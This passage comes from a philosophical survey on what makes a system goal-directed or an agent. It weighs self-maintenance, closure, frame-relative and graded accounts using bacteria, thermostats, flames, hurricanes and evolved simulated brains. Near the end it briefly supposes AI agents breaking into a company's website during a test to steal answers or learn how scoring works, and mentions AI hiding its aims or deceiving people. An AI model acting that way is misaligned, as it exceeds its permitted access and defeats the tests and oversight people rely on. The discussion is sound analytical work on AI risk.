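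The second reply also leads to an unexpected ranking of simple systems. A bacterium swimming toward sugar compares the current concentration with that of a few moments earlier, and changes direction less often when the concentration is rising. It has an internal record of the recent past, but no representation of the place where it will end up. The thermostat has a dial that marks the temperature at which it will stop heating. If having a goal means representing an outcome, the thermostat has the better claim to one, so anyone who thinks that the bacterium has goals and the thermostat doesn't must be relying on some other difference between them.

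## Goals that arise from self-maintenance

Some theories hold that a system has goals of its own only if its activity keeps it in existence, because only then can an outcome be good or bad for the system itself. A bacterium meets this condition because it falls apart unless it keeps taking in food and rebuilding its own parts, so sugar is good for it whatever an observer thinks. A thermostat does not meet it, since it can lie in a drawer for years and still work when somebody wires it up again. A room at 20° is good for the people in it, but the thermostat is no worse off at 10°.

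Goals that arise from self-maintenance are intrinsic in the sense that they come from the process by which a system produces itself. Under theories of this kind, whether a system has goals depends on how it works inside, but it doesn't need to represent anything, so a bacterium can count as having a goal.

### From Kant to Nicholson

The contrast between the two kinds of purpose took its modern form in Immanuel Kant's *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790). Nahas explains that Kant thought organisms and artefacts both have an intricate order that matter would be extremely unlikely to form by itself. But organisms also grow, repair themselves and reproduce, and each of their parts is both a means and an end for the others. A tree's roots supply its leaves with water and the leaves supply the roots with sugar, whereas the wheels of a watch move one another but do not make or repair one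 another.

This left two problems: how such intricate structures could arise, and how living things come to behave as if for a purpose. Many people think Darwin solved the first. Mayr believed that genetics had solved the second with the idea of a genetic program, which natural selection produces and the cells of a growing organism carry out. Nahas objects that this still treats an organism as a kind of artefact. An artefact has a purpose only because some agent has one, so artefacts cannot explain how agents come to have purposes.

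Nicholson (2013), in *Organisms*, compares machines and organisms by who benefits from what they do. The pump in an air conditioner helps the machine to work, and the machine keeps its owner cool. An elephant's heart helps to keep the elephant alive, but the elephant doesn't in turn serve anything else. Nicholson concludes that hearts have functions but elephants do not, unless people put elephants to work.

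Like Okasha, he accepts behaviour as evidence of purpose but denies that purpose consists in it. Against Rosenblueth and Wiener, he cites a mechanical duck that the engineer Vaucanson exhibited in the eighteenth century. The duck swallowed grain and later excreted, and it influenced scientific debates about digestion. An examination after Vaucanson's death revealed that somebody had loaded the droppings before each performance. The story is a weaker objection to behavioural definitions than it seems, because a better test of behaviour, such as giving the duck dyed grain or no grain, would have exposed the trick.

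Nicholson's stronger argument is that organisms, unlike machines, cannot be switched off. A thermostat or a torpedo still exists when it is off, because its structure does not depend on its activity. An organism constantly breaks down and replaces its own materials, so it cannot stop without losing its structure. Frozen bacteria are an exception, since laboratories can halt their activity and revive them years later. A defender can answer that freezing also halts the decay. At any temperature at which the bacterium could live, it must keep replacing its materials to survive.

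An artificial system could meet Nicholson's requirement of self-maintenance. If biologists built a self-maintaining cell from scratch, he would grant that it acted on its own behalf. On his view, the thermostat's goal is extrinsic because the thermostat does not maintain itself, and a machine that did would no longer be a mere instrument of its makers.

### Three conditions for agency

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) gives three conditions for agency. A system must be an individual, be the source of its own activity, and regulate that activity by its own norms.

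Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that an agent has to mark itself off from its surroundings, as a cell does by producing its own membrane. An observer can treat a table, a pen, a lamp and a computer as a single workplace, but nothing in these objects makes them a unit. If every system owed its boundary to an observer, that observer would need a second observer to define its own boundary, and so on without end.

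They consider two ways of saying what makes a system the source of its activity, and find a counterexample to each. The first is that an agent supplies the energy for what it does. This fails for a gliding bird, as it did for the soaring vulture. The second is that changes in the agent regularly come before changes in its surroundings. But a person diving from a cliff and a person falling from it move through the air in almost the same way, and only the diver is acting.

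Their own answer is that an agent changes the terms of its interaction with the environment. If *S* is the state of the system and *E* the state of the environment, each affects the other:

d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*, *E*) and d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*, *E*).

Both equations hold under certain conditions, and the system can sometimes change one of these conditions, *p*, by an amount that depends on its own state: Δ*p* = *H*(*S*). The diver, for example, uses her muscles to leave solid ground, and so determines that gravity will make her fall.

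Requiring norms excludes the tremors of Parkinson's disease, which come from the person's own body but serve no goal. Norms also make failure possible, so a bacterium can fail to find food, while a planet cannot fail to obey the laws of nature. The norm has to come from the system itself, and a living cell has such a norm because it survives only if certain reactions continue.

Barandiaran and colleagues classify the first four systems in the table as shown. The last row applies their conditions to the thermostat.

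| System | Is it an individual? | Is it the source of the activity? | Does the activity answer to its own norm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the cell benefits |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kitten whose mother warms it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bacterium swimming toward food | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thermostat | No | Partly | No |

The thermostat changes how the room gains heat, much as the diver changes her contact with the ground. But its parts do not produce or sustain one another, and its continued existence doesn't depend on keeping the room at 20°.

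Barandiaran and colleagues then describe how a network of processes could meet all three conditions. Each process depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down if isolated. The network is an agent if it also adjusts its interaction with the environment in ways that help maintain some of these processes. Living things that have to regulate their surroundings in this way qualify, but the network need not be alive.

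Taken literally, the last clause excludes some failures. If a bacterium swims toward a chemical that resembles food but cannot nourish it, the swimming does nothing to maintain the bacterium, so it would not count as an action. Yet it looks like the kind of failure that norms are meant to allow. The definition therefore has to say that the adjustment usually helps, which lets it explain why swimming toward the false food is a mistake. Hill and colleagues had to assume that organisms have survival goals, but on this account those goals follow from how organisms stay in existence.

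### How constraints maintain one another

Almost everything on earth depends on something else, so the idea of a network of mutually dependent processes needs a stricter definition. *Biological organisation as closure of constraints* (Montévil and Mossio, 2015) provides one by separating processes from constraints. A constraint channels a process but stays the same, in the relevant respect, while the process takes place. For example, the wall of an artery guides the blood and does not change during a heartbeat. Over a longer period the wall wears, and the body has to repair it.

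To find out whether a system has what they call closure, one can proceed in four steps.

1. Choose a process and identify a constraint that channels it.
2. Look at a longer period, over which that constraint decays, and find the process that repairs or replaces it.
3. Find a constraint on this repair process.
4. Continue in the same way. The constraints are closed if each depends on another in the set and also helps to maintain another in the set.

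A much simplified bacterium has a loop of three.

| Constraint | What it channels | What this helps to maintain |
|---|---|---|
| Membrane | Keeps molecules concentrated inside the cell | Ribosomes, which assemble from those molecules |
| Ribosomes | Join amino acids into proteins | Enzymes |
| Enzymes | Speed up the reactions that make fatty molecules | Membrane |

Only the constraints form a loop. Sugar enters the cell and waste leaves it, and the sugar is not a constraint because the cell uses it up. *Biological Autonomy* (Moreno and Mossio, 2015) describes an organism's physical and chemical processes as an open regime, and the dependence between its constraints as a closed one.

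The loop gives meaning to the claim that a part is there for something. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, define functions as causal relations that belong to such a closure. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. The pumping helps maintain the lungs and other organs the heart depends on, while the noise maintains nothing, so only the pumping is a function. Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, argue that the organisation as a whole is directed at its own existence in the same sense. The heart is there today partly because it pumped yesterday, and this explanation involves no designer or mental state.

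The self-maintenance account also doesn't require an evolutionary history. On this account, unlike Butlin's, the replica formed by chance in a swamp would have goals immediately, because its organs would already be maintaining one another. Nicholson considers this independence from history an advantage, because physiologists and molecular biologists assign functions to parts without investigating how they evolved.

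Reproduction is harder to explain as self-maintenance. A Pacific salmon dies after spawning, so spawning does not help keep it alive. Nicholson replies that parent and offspring are instances of one organisation, which maintains itself across generations. This makes reproduction functional, but the good it serves is then that of the organisation across generations, whereas the argument began from the fact that an individual organism can cease to exist.

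### Goals other than survival

Much of what people want has little to do with staying alive. To account for such goals, Barandiaran and Rama (2025), in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, look for self-maintenance in behaviour as well as in metabolism. A habit can maintain itself because each performance strengthens the nerves and muscles that make another performance likely.

A single habit is not enough to create norms, and Barandiaran and Rama compare it to a parasite. Norms appear when many habits depend on one another, so that performing one can support or undermine the rest. For example, a violinist's practising, performing and travelling depend on one another, and an injured finger threatens all of them even if it doesn't endanger her life.

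On this account, goals are temporary constraints on how a system uses its habits. For its behaviour to be directed at a goal, the system must begin the action in relation to the goal, compensate for disturbances or try another strategy, and end the action appropriately. It can do the last by recognising success and moving on, by persisting, or by giving up in a coherent way. Scheffler's cat can meet all three requirements at an empty mousehole, because ending appropriately does not depend on there being a mouse, whereas a marble at the bottom of a bowl merely comes to rest.

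Barandiaran and Rama apply the requirements to an error that the psychologist Jean Piaget described. An adult hides a toy in place A several times, and a baby finds it each time. The adult then hides the toy in place B while the baby watches, but the baby reaches for A again. Barandiaran and Rama argue that the baby's behaviour is goal-directed and that the error is a breakdown of coordination between the baby's own goals and patterns of movement. The error can therefore be identified without comparing the baby's reach with what natural selection favoured.

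The approach explains how a goal can matter to an agent without helping it to survive, but it produces some odd norms. A smoker's habits may support one another as firmly as a violinist's, in which case quitting threatens an organisation that the smoker's own activity has built. Whether quitting is good for the smoker then depends on whether it is judged by its effect on the body or on the habits.

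### Autonomy without agency

*A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) separates having goals from being an agent, which the theories so far tend to treat as occurring together. A system is autonomous if it regenerates the constraints on which it depends while exchanging matter and energy with its surroundings. It is goal-directed if its organisation favours changes that keep it viable. It is an agent only if it also anticipates, meaning that it produces and revises an internal structure that adjusts its interactions with the environment according to what may happen next.

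A cell that restored its internal balance after each disturbance, but never prepared for one, would therefore have a goal without being an agent. Someone who finds it absurd to call such a cell an agent could still accept that it has a goal. A thermostat is further from being an agent, because people chose what it measures, what it controls and what counts as success.

López-Díaz and Gershenson object that some theories, including that of Barandiaran and colleagues, equate agency with robust self-stabilisation and so do not distinguish a cell from a flame or a thermostat. The objection is unfair about the thermostat, which fails Barandiaran and colleagues' 2009 conditions because its parts do not sustain one another, but the flame is a more serious problem for their account.

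They also propose a test for closure. An investigator specifies a phenomenon, boundary and timescale, maps which parts produce or repair which others, then disables one part to see whether the system restores it. The investigator repeats the analysis with other boundaries and timescales. One of their proposed measures, the semantic closure index, concerns the parts that turn signals into actions. It is the share of these parts, weighted by their importance to survival, that the system produces itself and that make a difference when disturbed. A thermostat scores 0, while a cell that makes its own receptors and motors but depends on an experimenter for one component with a fifth of the total weight scores 0.8.

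### Candle flames and hurricanes

The heat of a candle flame turns the wax in the wick to vapour, the vapour burns, and the hot gas rises and pulls in fresh air. Each process depends on another and enables another, and none would continue alone. The flame therefore seems to be an individual by the 2009 definition. A hurricane works in a similar way on a larger scale. Moist air rises and releases heat as its water condenses, which lowers the pressure at the surface and draws in more moist air.

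The off-switch argument does not exclude self-organising systems such as flames and tornadoes either. McGilchrist, who endorses the argument, says that waterfalls and tornadoes also lack an off switch. He quotes the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who said that a flame, like an animal, cannot be stopped, taken apart and started again. Mossio and Bich concede that it is still controversial whether such systems determine themselves in some simpler way, but they think full closure is highly unlikely outside biology.

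One reply is that the flame does not maintain its own constraints. The wick channels the wax, but a candle-maker made the wick, and the flame gradually destroys it. López-Díaz and Gershenson's test distinguishes the flame from a cell. If somebody cuts off the wick, the flame goes out and no new wick grows, whereas a cell can repair a small tear in its membrane. Barandiaran and Rama likewise contrast vortices with living things, which produce their own parts, though they note that this point is disputed.

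The hurricane is a harder case for that reply because nobody made its parts. The ring of cloud round the eye and the low pressure at the centre both persist while the air in them is continually replaced. The low pressure guides air toward the ring, and the heat released in the ring keeps the pressure low. If these are two constraints, each maintains the other and the hurricane has closure. A defender can plausibly say that they are two aspects of one flow, like a whirlpool's rim and centre. But the definition of a constraint gives no test for when two lasting features of a flow are really one, so whether the hurricane has closure depends on how the investigator divides it up.

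The other reply is that organisms regulate themselves. When a hurricane drifts over cold water, it weakens and does nothing to get back to warm water. A bacterium that swims into a region with less food tends to find its way to one with more. The third of Barandiaran and colleagues' equations matters here because the hurricane and the sea affect each other, but the hurricane does not adjust that interaction to keep itself going.

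Requiring regulation is not enough to exclude the flame, however. Many candle wicks curl as they burn, so the tip bends into the hottest part of the flame and burns away. This keeps the wick short and the flame steady. The flame thus changes a condition of its own burning in a way that helps sustain it. To exclude it, the criterion must also require that the system produce the part that does the regulating, as the bacterium produces its receptors and flagella.

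The two replies therefore work best as a single requirement. A system has goals of its own if it uses parts that it makes and maintains to regulate its interaction with its surroundings. This excludes the flame, which does not make its wick, and the hurricane, which does not regulate anything, and nobody has to decide how many constraints a storm contains. Nagel and Sommerhoff already looked for compensation for disturbances, which they treated as persistence. The requirement adds that the system must make and maintain the parts it uses to compensate.

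### Missiles and chess engines

The same requirement excludes systems that many people would call goal-directed. A heat-seeking missile does not build its own parts, and it destroys itself when it hits its target. A chess engine is no worse off after losing. Nicholson accepts this result and says that such devices only simulate purposive behaviour.

The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic goals is of little use to a pilot whose aircraft is being chased by a heat-seeking missile. She needs to know that the missile will follow her if she turns and may follow a flare if she drops one, and she can work this out only by treating it as seeking heat. If a definition of goal-directedness is meant to support such predictions, one that requires goals to arise from self-maintenance excludes far too many systems. Its defenders, however, are asking for whom an outcome is good or bad, and the missile's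 success is good only for the people who fired it. Calling the missile's goal extrinsic records this but leaves open whether the missile counts as goal-directed. López-Díaz and Gershenson do not settle that either, since they place machines with externally assigned goals on a side branch of their scheme instead of leaving them out.

Self-sacrifice is a difficult case for the view that goals arise from self-maintenance. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends has a goal if anybody does, yet he ends his existence just as the missile does. Barandiaran and Rama could say that his act expresses the loyalties and habits that made him who he was. The missile's flight does not arise from any comparable organisation. This is a reasonable answer, but it implies that an act can have an intrinsic goal without helping to maintain anything, provided the agent was self-maintaining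 until then.

A machine does not maintain itself just because its survival depends on its performance. Suppose a company deletes every chess program that loses a match. Winning keeps a program in existence, but the company maintains it, so the program is in roughly the position of the kitten whose mother keeps it warm. If we draw the boundary round the program and the company together, the larger system does maintain itself. Abel and colleagues argue that the 2009 conditions always depend on where we draw the boundary. López-Díaz and Gershenson regard closure as independent of material, so a machine that regenerated its own working parts could qualify. Conventional machines do not, because they depend on their makers for those parts.

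### Two brains that evolved for one task

A system might also form a causal unit without producing its own parts. Albantakis used her evolved block-catchers to study what such unity would contribute to having goals. Their simulated world was 16 squares wide and 36 high, and its left and right edges joined. Blocks fell one at a time, drifting left or right, and the block-catcher below could move one square at each step. It had two sensors, two motors and up to four inner elements, each either on or off. The brains began with no connections. Random mutation added them, and selection favoured the block-catchers that handled the most blocks correctly.

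One way to look for a goal in such a brain is to measure how much it represents. Albantakis describes a measure that other researchers had introduced,

*R* = *H*(*E* : *M* | *S*),

which is the information that the inner states *M* carry about features of the environment *E*, beyond what the sensors *S* are registering at that moment. A camera scores 0, since it only copies what is in front of it. Representation rose as the creatures evolved, but even versions with ten inner elements reached only about 0.6 bits in a similar task. Albantakis has a more basic objection. An experimenter chooses which features belong to *E*, such as a block's size, and, as with the probes that recovered a language model's map, finding the information does not establish that the brain uses it.

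She therefore turns to how the elements affect one another. For example, an element might switch on only if both of its inputs were on. The inputs have four possible earlier states. If the element is on, only one of them can have occurred, so its state gives log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information about them. If it is off, three remain possible, and its state gives only log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.42 bits. Integrated information theory measures such constraints on the past and the future, treating every possible state as equally likely so that the result reflects causation rather than correlation. Φ measures how much of the information in these constraints is lost when one divides the system.

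Of the thirteen populations that mastered the task, six had evolved feedback connections. The two brains that Albantakis compares were equally fit, so integration gave no advantage in this task. In a harder task that required more memory, evolution tended to produce more integrated brains, probably because feedback achieves the same results with fewer elements. She accepts that a network without feedback could in principle solve any task if it had enough elements and time.

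The unit in the integrated brain leaves out the sensors, which receive nothing from the rest of the brain, and the motors, which send nothing back. Albantakis concludes that only a brain with such a unit could have goals of its own, because the forward-only brain contains nothing that goals could belong to. But the unit's two elements can form at most three mechanisms. These might distinguish "same" from "different", but could hardly distinguish a small block from a large one.

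This conclusion depends on integrated information theory, a contested theory of consciousness. The theory assigns zero integrated information to every forward-only network, even one that matched a human's behaviour exactly, and a value above zero to a pair of switches that copy each other. Someone who doubts that this kind of unity matters will conclude that the two block-catchers are equally good and differ only in their wiring.

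The theory also raises a difficulty for the example, because Albantakis holds that information is causally relevant only if some physical mechanism embodies it. Her creatures exist as a program, and the physical mechanisms are the circuits of the computer that ran it. Strictly, the Φ she calculates would belong to a physical device built with the same connections. Even that device would not meet the criteria of Nicholson or of Barandiaran and colleagues. Its two linked elements would constrain each other's states from moment to moment, but neither would make or repair the other, and both would remain intact when switched off.

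## Whether counting simple systems is a mistake at all

Critics who say that a definition of goal-directedness admits too many systems usually assume that stones and thermostats have no goals. On this view, a definition that admits them gets a fact wrong, as a list of mammals does if it includes the shark. A defender can deny that there is any such fact, just as there is no fact about whether a daisy is a weed apart from whether somebody wants it there. The defender might argue that having a goal depends on how somebody describes the system, that it comes in degrees, or that the right definition depends on what people want to use it for.

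### Agency relative to a frame

Abel and colleagues argue that nobody can say whether a system is an agent without first choosing a frame, which consists of a boundary, a set of causal variables, a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful, and a standard for what counts as adapting. They argue separately that each of these choices is necessary.

The physicist Niels Bohr illustrated the choice of boundary with a person holding a stick. The stick seems to be part of what is exploring the room when she feels her way through the dark with it, but it is one of the things around her when she looks at it. One can likewise draw the boundary of a learning program around its whole neural network and its random-number generator, or around only the last few layers of the network, and the choice can change which policy is optimal.

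The source of an action depends on which variables the observer chooses, as Kenton and colleagues found for decisions. When a wrecking ball hits a wall, one could describe falling over as the wall's action, although the energy came from the ball and its operator. Any behaviour fits some goal, so the observer also needs a principle for dismissing trivial goals, such as a preference for simple goals. The observer must also decide which changes count as adaptation. A mouse that always goes to the side with the cheese adapts if any change in its moves counts, but not if its rule for choosing moves has to change.

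Abel and colleagues conclude that agency depends on arbitrary choices, but their arguments don't establish this. For the source of action and for adaptation, they claim only that two frames give different answers in some cases. This could be true even if one frame were much better than the other.

Speed also depends on a frame. A passenger sitting on a train may be moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track and not at all relative to her seat. Both frames are valid, but it would be false to say that she is at rest relative to the track. Similarly, once an observer has fully specified a frame, the observer can't choose whether the thermostat is an agent in it. Physicists have a rule for converting speeds from one frame to another, and they know which quantities stay the same. The theory of agency still lacks such a rule, and because Abel and colleagues leave a formal definition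 of frames to later work, it is not yet clear what, if anything, stays the same across frames for agents.

Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, describes a case in which the boundary alone determines whether a system counts as goal-directed. A gas fills two chambers with a small door between them. An imaginary demon, from a thought experiment by the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, opens the door only for molecules coming from the right, so all of them eventually end up on the left. Samengo holds that a process is goal-directed if and only if many possible starting states lead to a few final ones, meaning that the system's entropy falls.

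Suppose 100 molecules can be distributed between the chambers in 2¹⁰⁰ ways at the start and only one way at the end, so the gas has lost 100 bits of entropy. The demon had to record where each molecule came from, and its memory now holds those 100 bits. To an observer who leaves the demon out of the system, the gas behaves as if its goal were to shrink. But when the demon is included, the total entropy has stayed the same, so nothing in the system has pursued a goal.

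This is a very liberal definition. A marble that settles at the bottom of a bowl qualifies, because it ends up there wherever it starts. Samengo accepts that even a trivial local fall in entropy seems to be enough. However, she does not conclude that every attribution of a goal is equally good. An observer has to weigh the convenience of describing the gas as having a goal against the errors this causes. For example, if the demon stops working at weekends, anyone who expects the gas to keep shrinking then will be wrong.

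Abel and colleagues also suggest that observers could choose between frames by their predictive or explanatory power, though they leave the question open. If observers choose this way, the critic can restate the original complaint. A frame in which a stone has a goal is a poor one because, as Dennett said of the lectern, it predicts nothing that people didn't already know. Relativity is also a risky defence for anyone who wants to count the thermostat as an agent, because it equally allows frames in which a person is not an agent.

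### What a measurement of goals reveals

Rajcic and Søgaard apply a similar argument to measurement. They hold that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system, so it cannot reveal an objective property of the system. Several interpretations of one system can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. They accept that researchers can keep using these measures, which may be useful heuristics, but want them to state their assumptions openly and use the measures only in suitable settings.

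The score depends on the model, but it can still provide information about the system. If we keep the model of the grid fixed, the mouse that tracks the cheese scores 1 bit and the mouse that tosses a coin scores 0. This difference comes from the mice, because the model is the same for both.

Conflicting results from different measures give Rajcic and Søgaard better support. A mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer give nearly the same reading, which is one reason to think they measure something in the room. The thermostat that is stuck on, however, gets the highest possible score on maximum-entropy goal-directedness, while Orseau and colleagues' comparison classifies it as a device. As long as the results differ this much for such a simple system, it is hard to argue that the measures all detect the same property.

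Rajcic and Søgaard would prefer to study realistic simulations in which many AI agents interact. Researchers could watch how features such as persistence and sensitivity to norms develop under different conditions, without first defining goals. They acknowledge that the results would be relevant only if the simulation resembled real use, which keeps changing. Another problem is that an agent can be persistent only with respect to some outcome. An agent that repeatedly tries to get into a locked server is persistent at getting in, but may be neglecting the task it was given. Simulations would provide much more evidence, but an observer would still have to propose goals to interpret it.

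Okasha asks whether goal attributions in biology state facts, reflect a human bias or serve as useful heuristics, and gives different answers for different parts of biology. He thinks some animals probably do act on mental representations of their goals, so saying that they have goals in this sense can be literally true. It can also be false, as with *Portia* spiders, which make detours around obstacles to reach their prey, even when this means losing sight of it. The spiders seem to study the ground and plan a route first, but experiments have shown that they follow a simple rule, using the horizontal lines in view to decide which way to move at each moment. A biologist who was satisfied that the spider had planned its route would never have discovered the rule.

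Evolutionary biologists use the same language in another way. They may say that worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers because the workers want the queen's offspring to be reared instead. Okasha doesn't think the bee really wants this. The sentence is a convenient way of describing what the behaviour evolved to do, and the description is useful because an organism's traits usually contribute to one goal, its reproductive success.

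Treating an organism as a single agent sometimes fails even as a heuristic. Some male fruit flies carry genes on the X chromosome that prevent them from producing sperm with a Y chromosome. These flies produce far fewer viable sperm, but the trait spread because it benefits the X chromosome. An ant infected with a liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to eat it. The fluke needs to get inside the sheep to complete its life cycle. Okasha warns that biologists who treat the fly or the ant as a single agent with one goal will not understand what they see.

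A heuristic attribution can therefore be a mistake, even for a thermostat, if it leads people to expect the wrong thing. Some people turn the dial to 30° to get a cold room to 20° sooner, but if the heater can only be on or off, the room warms no faster. Treating the thermostat as having a goal helps people predict when the heater will come on, but it misleads them if they also assume that it can try harder.

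### Degrees of agency

If goal-directedness came in degrees, a definition could count thermostats as goal-directed without putting them on a level with people. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung replaces the yes-or-no question of whether a system is an agent with a profile along five dimensions.

- Goal-directedness means that there are states the system reaches in many situations and maintains when something disturbs it, so that attributing goals to it helps people predict or understand what it does. A higher level requires the system to choose actions by calculating the value of their outcomes.
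- Autonomy means that it becomes active without anybody prompting it. A highly autonomous system also relies more on what it has learned than on what its designers built in.
- Efficacy means that it affects the world without needing a person to carry out its decisions.
- Planning means that it has learned to do things because they will be useful later. The further ahead it can plan, the higher it scores.
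- Intentionality means that it acts for reasons. Dung proposes that having beliefs and being able to reflect on one's reasons is enough for this.

Dung holds that a system needs at least a little goal-directedness to have any of the other four. A robot that moves completely at random may start by itself and knock things over, but it does so for no purpose and is not an agent.

The table shows the profiles of five systems. Dung does not discuss thermostats, so the second row applies his definitions to one.

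| System | Goal-directedness | Autonomy | Efficacy | Planning | Intentionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | None | None | None | None | None |
| Thermostat | A little | None or a little | None or a little | None | None |
| Bacterium | A little | A little | A little | None | None |
| Game-playing program trained by reinforcement learning | Some | Some | Low | Some | Doubtful |
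| Person with locked-in syndrome | High | High | None | High | High |

The thermostat keeps a room at one temperature despite disturbances, so it has a little goal-directedness. Its autonomy and efficacy depend on how strictly one reads the definitions. If setting the dial counts as activating it, the thermostat is a mere tool, like a television. If not, it counts as switching the heater on without prompting and warming the room without help, so it has the same profile as the bacterium.

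Profiles like these are more informative than a single verdict, but they don't always produce a ranking. Dung counts one system as having more agency than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. People with locked-in syndrome are conscious but can move only their eyes, and Dung says they lack efficacy. By his rule, such a person does not have more agency than a bacterium. Dung could reply that comparing the profiles is more useful than asking which has more agency overall, but people who want to rank systems may expect a person and a bacterium to be easy to rank.

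A scale still needs a zero point. Dung puts the pocket calculator there because it doesn't continuously seek or maintain any state, so attributing to it the goal of calculating correctly adds nothing. Yet somebody who knows nothing about the circuits can predict that entering 17 × 23 will display 391, just by assuming that the calculator will get the answer right. Dung could reply that this assumes only that the calculator works as designed. But he also thinks that the best way to predict a sufficiently complex language model is to attribute to it the goal of predicting text accurately. Like the calculator, that model only produces an output for each input. If predictive success is enough for having a goal, the calculator arguably has one too, but if a system must also maintain some state, it is unclear why the language model qualifies.

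Other graded accounts include even simpler systems. According to Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, the biologist Michael Levin places goal-directed systems on a continuum, from cells that organise themselves into tissues to whole organisms. Beni and Friston sympathise with this view but object that a group of cells forming an organ does not seem to have the same kind of agency as a person. To distinguish the two, they use the free energy principle, which describes living things as reducing the mismatch between what they expect and what they observe.

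On this theory, a system has a model *m* of how states of the world *s* cause observations *o*, and it reduces a quantity called free energy:

*F* = −log P(*o* | *m*) + KL[*Q*(*s*) ‖ P(*s* | *o*, *m*)].

The first term measures how surprising the observation is under the model. The second measures how far the system's estimate *Q* of the state of the world is from the estimate that the observation supports. Suppose an animal feels very hot, and its model gives that feeling a probability of 1/8. In base 2, the first term is then 3 bits. If the animal moves into the shade, and its model gives the cooler feeling there a probability of 1/2, the first term falls to 1 bit. The animal can reduce the second term by correcting its estimate, which here means realising that it is hot.

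Beni and Friston point out that one can describe a cooling cup of tea or evolution by natural selection in the same terms. Unlike either of these, a person adding cold milk to her tea can consider what would happen if she acted differently, because she has a model of how the milk will change the temperature. She can also weigh the risk of scalding her tongue against what she would learn from a small sip. They call this ability to model the future results of one's own actions temporal depth, and use it to separate agents from systems with only a basic kind of goal-directedness.

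Temporal depth explains the difference between tea and a tea drinker, but it does little to resolve the cases that critics of liberal definitions usually raise. A thermostat that responds only to the present temperature has no more temporal depth than the tea, and Beni and Friston place single cells at the shallow end too. They also leave unsettled where goal-directedness begins. They attribute a form of it to the cup of tea, yet write that "you and I can have 'goals', but the weather cannot".

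Perhaps no real system needs to score zero for goal-directedness. Every object has mass, and the concept is useful because a lorry has much more than a feather. If goal-directedness were like mass, a definition that applied to everything could still be informative, which answers the triviality complaint. But people can weigh feathers accurately, whereas on Kosoy's measure the choice of programming language can decide whether a simple system scores above or below zero. Measuring degrees of goal-directedness also doesn't help with indeterminacy about which goal a system has, because we could know how strongly goal-directed a mouse is without knowing whether it wants this piece of cheese or any cheese.

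### What the definition is for

Which errors matter in a definition of goal-directedness depends on whether the aim is to predict the risks of AI, to decide what has moral status or to classify living things. Counting too many systems as agents may be acceptable if missing one would be worse, just as makers of smoke alarms accept some false alarms because a missed fire can kill people.

Writers on AI risk commonly expect a definition of goal-directedness not to count every utility function as a goal. The more goal-directed a system is, the more explaining its behaviour by its goals should improve on a mechanical explanation, the better it should adapt to new circumstances, and the further ahead it should look. A system needs only a minimal ability to reach its goal to count as goal-directed, but a more goal-directed system should pursue its goal more efficiently. The expectation about looking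 ahead is peculiar to this field. Psychologists would call an animal goal-directed even if it considered only the next few seconds, but an AI would have little reason to gather resources or hide its aims unless it considered the later effects of doing so.

A thermostat scores very low by these standards, so including it at the bottom of the scale does little harm. Missing a dangerous system would be much worse. Dung thinks autonomy, efficacy and planning also affect how dangerous a goal-directed system could be. People can more easily stop a system that acts only when prompted or that needs them to carry out its decisions, although it might still deceive them, or they might deliberately use it to harm others.

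Researchers disagree about where to start when defining goal-directedness. Some start with the arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous and look for the traits these arguments rely on, such as making long-term plans. They expect to find a loose cluster of traits, and think agency is as unlikely to have a formal definition as "table" or "democracy". Others start with intuitions about clear cases, look for a basic concept that fits them, and then adapt it to AI. The two methods overlap, because people who use intuitions about superintelligent machines are already thinking about the dangerous cases.

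Starting with the dangers of goal-directed AI gives a clear test for overgeneration, since a definition is too liberal if it includes systems to which the arguments for those dangers don't apply. It could also make the arguments circular, because if "goal-directed" just means having whatever traits make an AI dangerous, then goal-directed AI is dangerous by definition. Researchers can avoid this by describing the traits without mentioning danger, and then investigating whether systems that have them cause harm.

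Suppose AI agents break into another company's website during a test. They might be trying to steal the answers or to find out how the test is scored. If they wanted to learn about the scoring, hiding only the answers would leave their motive in place. An investigator studying the agents' behaviour and reasoning would have to choose between two goals that could both lead to the same attack, but would not have to decide whether thermostats have goals. For predicting risk, not knowing which goal a system has can therefore be a more serious problem than counting simple systems as agents.

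With moral status, the main danger is treating a minimal goal as more important than it is. A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. Most philosophers writing on the subject think this depends on the capacity for pleasant and unpleasant experiences, but some think a form of agency could be enough. Dung thinks minimal goal-directedness is necessary for any moral status based on agency, because a system that prefers nothing has no agency-based interests. He denies that it is sufficient, because a system's interests may not matter to it. The ability to plan might give a system long-term interests that its death would frustrate, and the ability to reflect on its interests and endorse them might make them matter. One can therefore say that a thermostat has a goal without granting it moral status.

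A liberal definition is a bigger problem for classification. Biologists want the members of a group to have something in common, so that studying one helps them understand the others. Okasha doubts that goal-directed processes form such a group, even with thermostats left out. A tadpole turns into a frog, an injured salamander regrows a limb and a salmon finds the stream where it hatched, but learning how one of these processes works reveals nothing about the others. He suggests that they may seem alike only because people react to them in the same way, since people tend from an early age to see purposes where there are none.

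Okasha thinks that goal-directed processes could still form a natural kind if they shared an internal mechanism, and that the most promising candidate is a representation of the end state that helps bring that state about. A definition based only on behaviour cannot ensure that the systems it covers share a mechanism. It would group salmon with a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl, and a biologist would learn nothing about salmon by studying the marble.

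## Whether intrinsic criteria remove the problem

Critics who want to exclude the marble or the thermostat often propose counting only goals that belong to the system itself, not those that a designer, user or observer gives it. Whether this helps depends on what they mean by "intrinsic". They may mean that the system's present organisation determines the goal, that the goal arises from the system's own activity and serves it, or that the goal exists for the system as a causal unit.

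### Goals fixed by present organisation

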